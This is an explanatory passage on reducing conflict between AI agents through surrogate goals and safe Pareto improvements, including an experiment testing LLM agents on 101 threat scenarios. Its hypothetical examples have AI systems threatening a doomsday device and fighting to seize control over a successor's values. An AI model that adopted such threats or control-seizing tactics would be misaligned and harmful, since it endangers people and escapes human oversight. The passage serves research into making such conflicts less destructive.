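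In this example, the harm happens because neither system will back down, so perfect obedience to the refusal rule wouldn't prevent it. Threats could also matter a great deal if L is large enough, even if they were rare and almost nobody paid. One executed threat that destroyed a billion dollars' worth of property would do as much harm as 100,000 disclosures of letters like Bob's.

DiGiovanni thinks capable AI systems will probably adopt remedies by default, though he calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". Early systems, or the people supervising them, might make crude commitments that rule out better arrangements later. He wants to test current models for such mistakes. He expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, however, and isn't sure how much these would reveal about future systems. The case for concern thus depends mainly on the size of the possible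 harm and on theoretical arguments about commitment.

Very few people work on the remedies. In 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program* put the total at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

### Surrogate goals

One proposed remedy is to make threats harmless when they are carried out, without making them less effective. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published it the following year and named it "surrogate goals".

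*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with another Alice and Bob. Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she is $100 poorer and his business suffers.

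Bob can instead give the agent an additional goal of preventing Alice from burning $100. The agent must care about this exactly as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn $100, with the same chance of driving Bob out of the market as before and at the same cost to herself if the agent refuses. But if she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

Bob's agent is as open to blackmail as before, and he still loses the market whenever it gives in, but he avoids the harm from threats that fail. A surrogate goal would also help someone who plans to refuse but whom a blackmailer might misjudge. Under FDT, he loses e × L on average from such mistakes, and this loss would fall to almost nothing if blackmailers always threatened the surrogate instead. Like the pride that Schwarz recommends for Donald, a surrogate goal changes what the agent wants but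 not how it chooses.

But if the agent minds both threats equally, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni's agenda solves this by making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate. For example, the agent might be as likely to give in to a threat to burn $100 as to a threat to spend $105 on advertisements, so Alice can get the same result with a cheaper threat. A larger margin could compensate her for the risk that the agent doesn't care about burnt money. One could instead make the agent less willing to give in to threats of advertisements, but this could backfire if Alice failed to notice the surrogate and threatened Bob in the ordinary way.

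The surrogate also has to be about as bad for Alice to carry out as the original threat. If posting Bob's letters could send her to prison but destroying some of her own money could not, a badly chosen surrogate might encourage her to make more threats.

Alice must believe that the agent cares about something that doesn't matter to Bob. But the agent might not care about it either, because it doesn't matter to Bob. If the agent realizes that burning $100 doesn't harm Bob, it may refuse a threat it would otherwise have taken seriously.

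Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models could avoid this mistake. They wrote 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and checked whether an agent responded to both in the same way. Two approaches worked much better than simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal. One was to train the model further on examples. The other was to use three separate prompts, in which the model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation. The last prompt didn't mention surrogate goals, so the model couldn't dismiss the threat as harmless.

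Further training and the three-step method matched the ordinary responses about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects in other situations. It leaves the model's behaviour unchanged unless the model detects a surrogate threat. The further training used GPT-3.5, now an old model, and the agents could only give in or refuse. The results suggest that a designer can give an agent the required behaviour, but a real threatener would still have to notice and trust it.

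### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a "safe Pareto improvement". A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if it leaves nobody worse off whatever strategies the parties originally had. In symbols, suppose the parties would have used a set of strategies p, and a change f turns these into f(p). The change is safe if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

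for every party i and every p in the range under consideration, where uᵢ is the value of the result to party i.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. The first demands a 50% share. The second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. Under a safe Pareto improvement, each makes the same demand as before but adds a clause that if the other has a matching clause and they fail to agree, both will try to seize control without using any doomsday device. They still fight, but both prefer this to the device going off.

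The main attraction of such a clause is that the two systems don't have to agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which go to war because they define bullying differently, could adopt one and both keep their definitions. For instance, they could agree to abide by the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni cites single combat between champions as a historical precedent, though he thinks the comparison has important limits.

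Some parties may still not want to take part. If conflict becomes less destructive, one side may demand more because it has less to lose, and the other side might then be better off without the agreement. DiGiovanni suggests requiring each side to make the demand it would have made if the other had stayed out.

Even that may not be enough. A system might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would stay out. If the other side does stay out, the prospect of an agreement has made a real conflict more likely. Some researchers therefore favour the stricter requirement that a system demand no more than it would have if it had known the other side would stay out, but DiGiovanni considers the argument for it less clear.

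The parties may also want different safe Pareto improvements. If each proposed the one that suits it best, they would face another bargaining problem. According to DiGiovanni, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2024) shows that under certain conditions each party would choose to use the same improvement, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. Bob would then lose no more from a failed negotiation than the D he would lose by paying.

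That guarantee would remove most of the danger of refusing, but it depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the parties commit independently, that they don't expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join, and that each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni lists all three as assumptions to relax or understand better. He also says that one of the procedures in the 2024 paper needs correcting, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so encourages exploitation.

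Programs that can inspect each other's code might meet the verification requirement. But Alice and Bob can't read each other's minds, and Alice would have little reason to believe Bob if he said that seeing her burn $500 would hurt him as much as losing his promotion.
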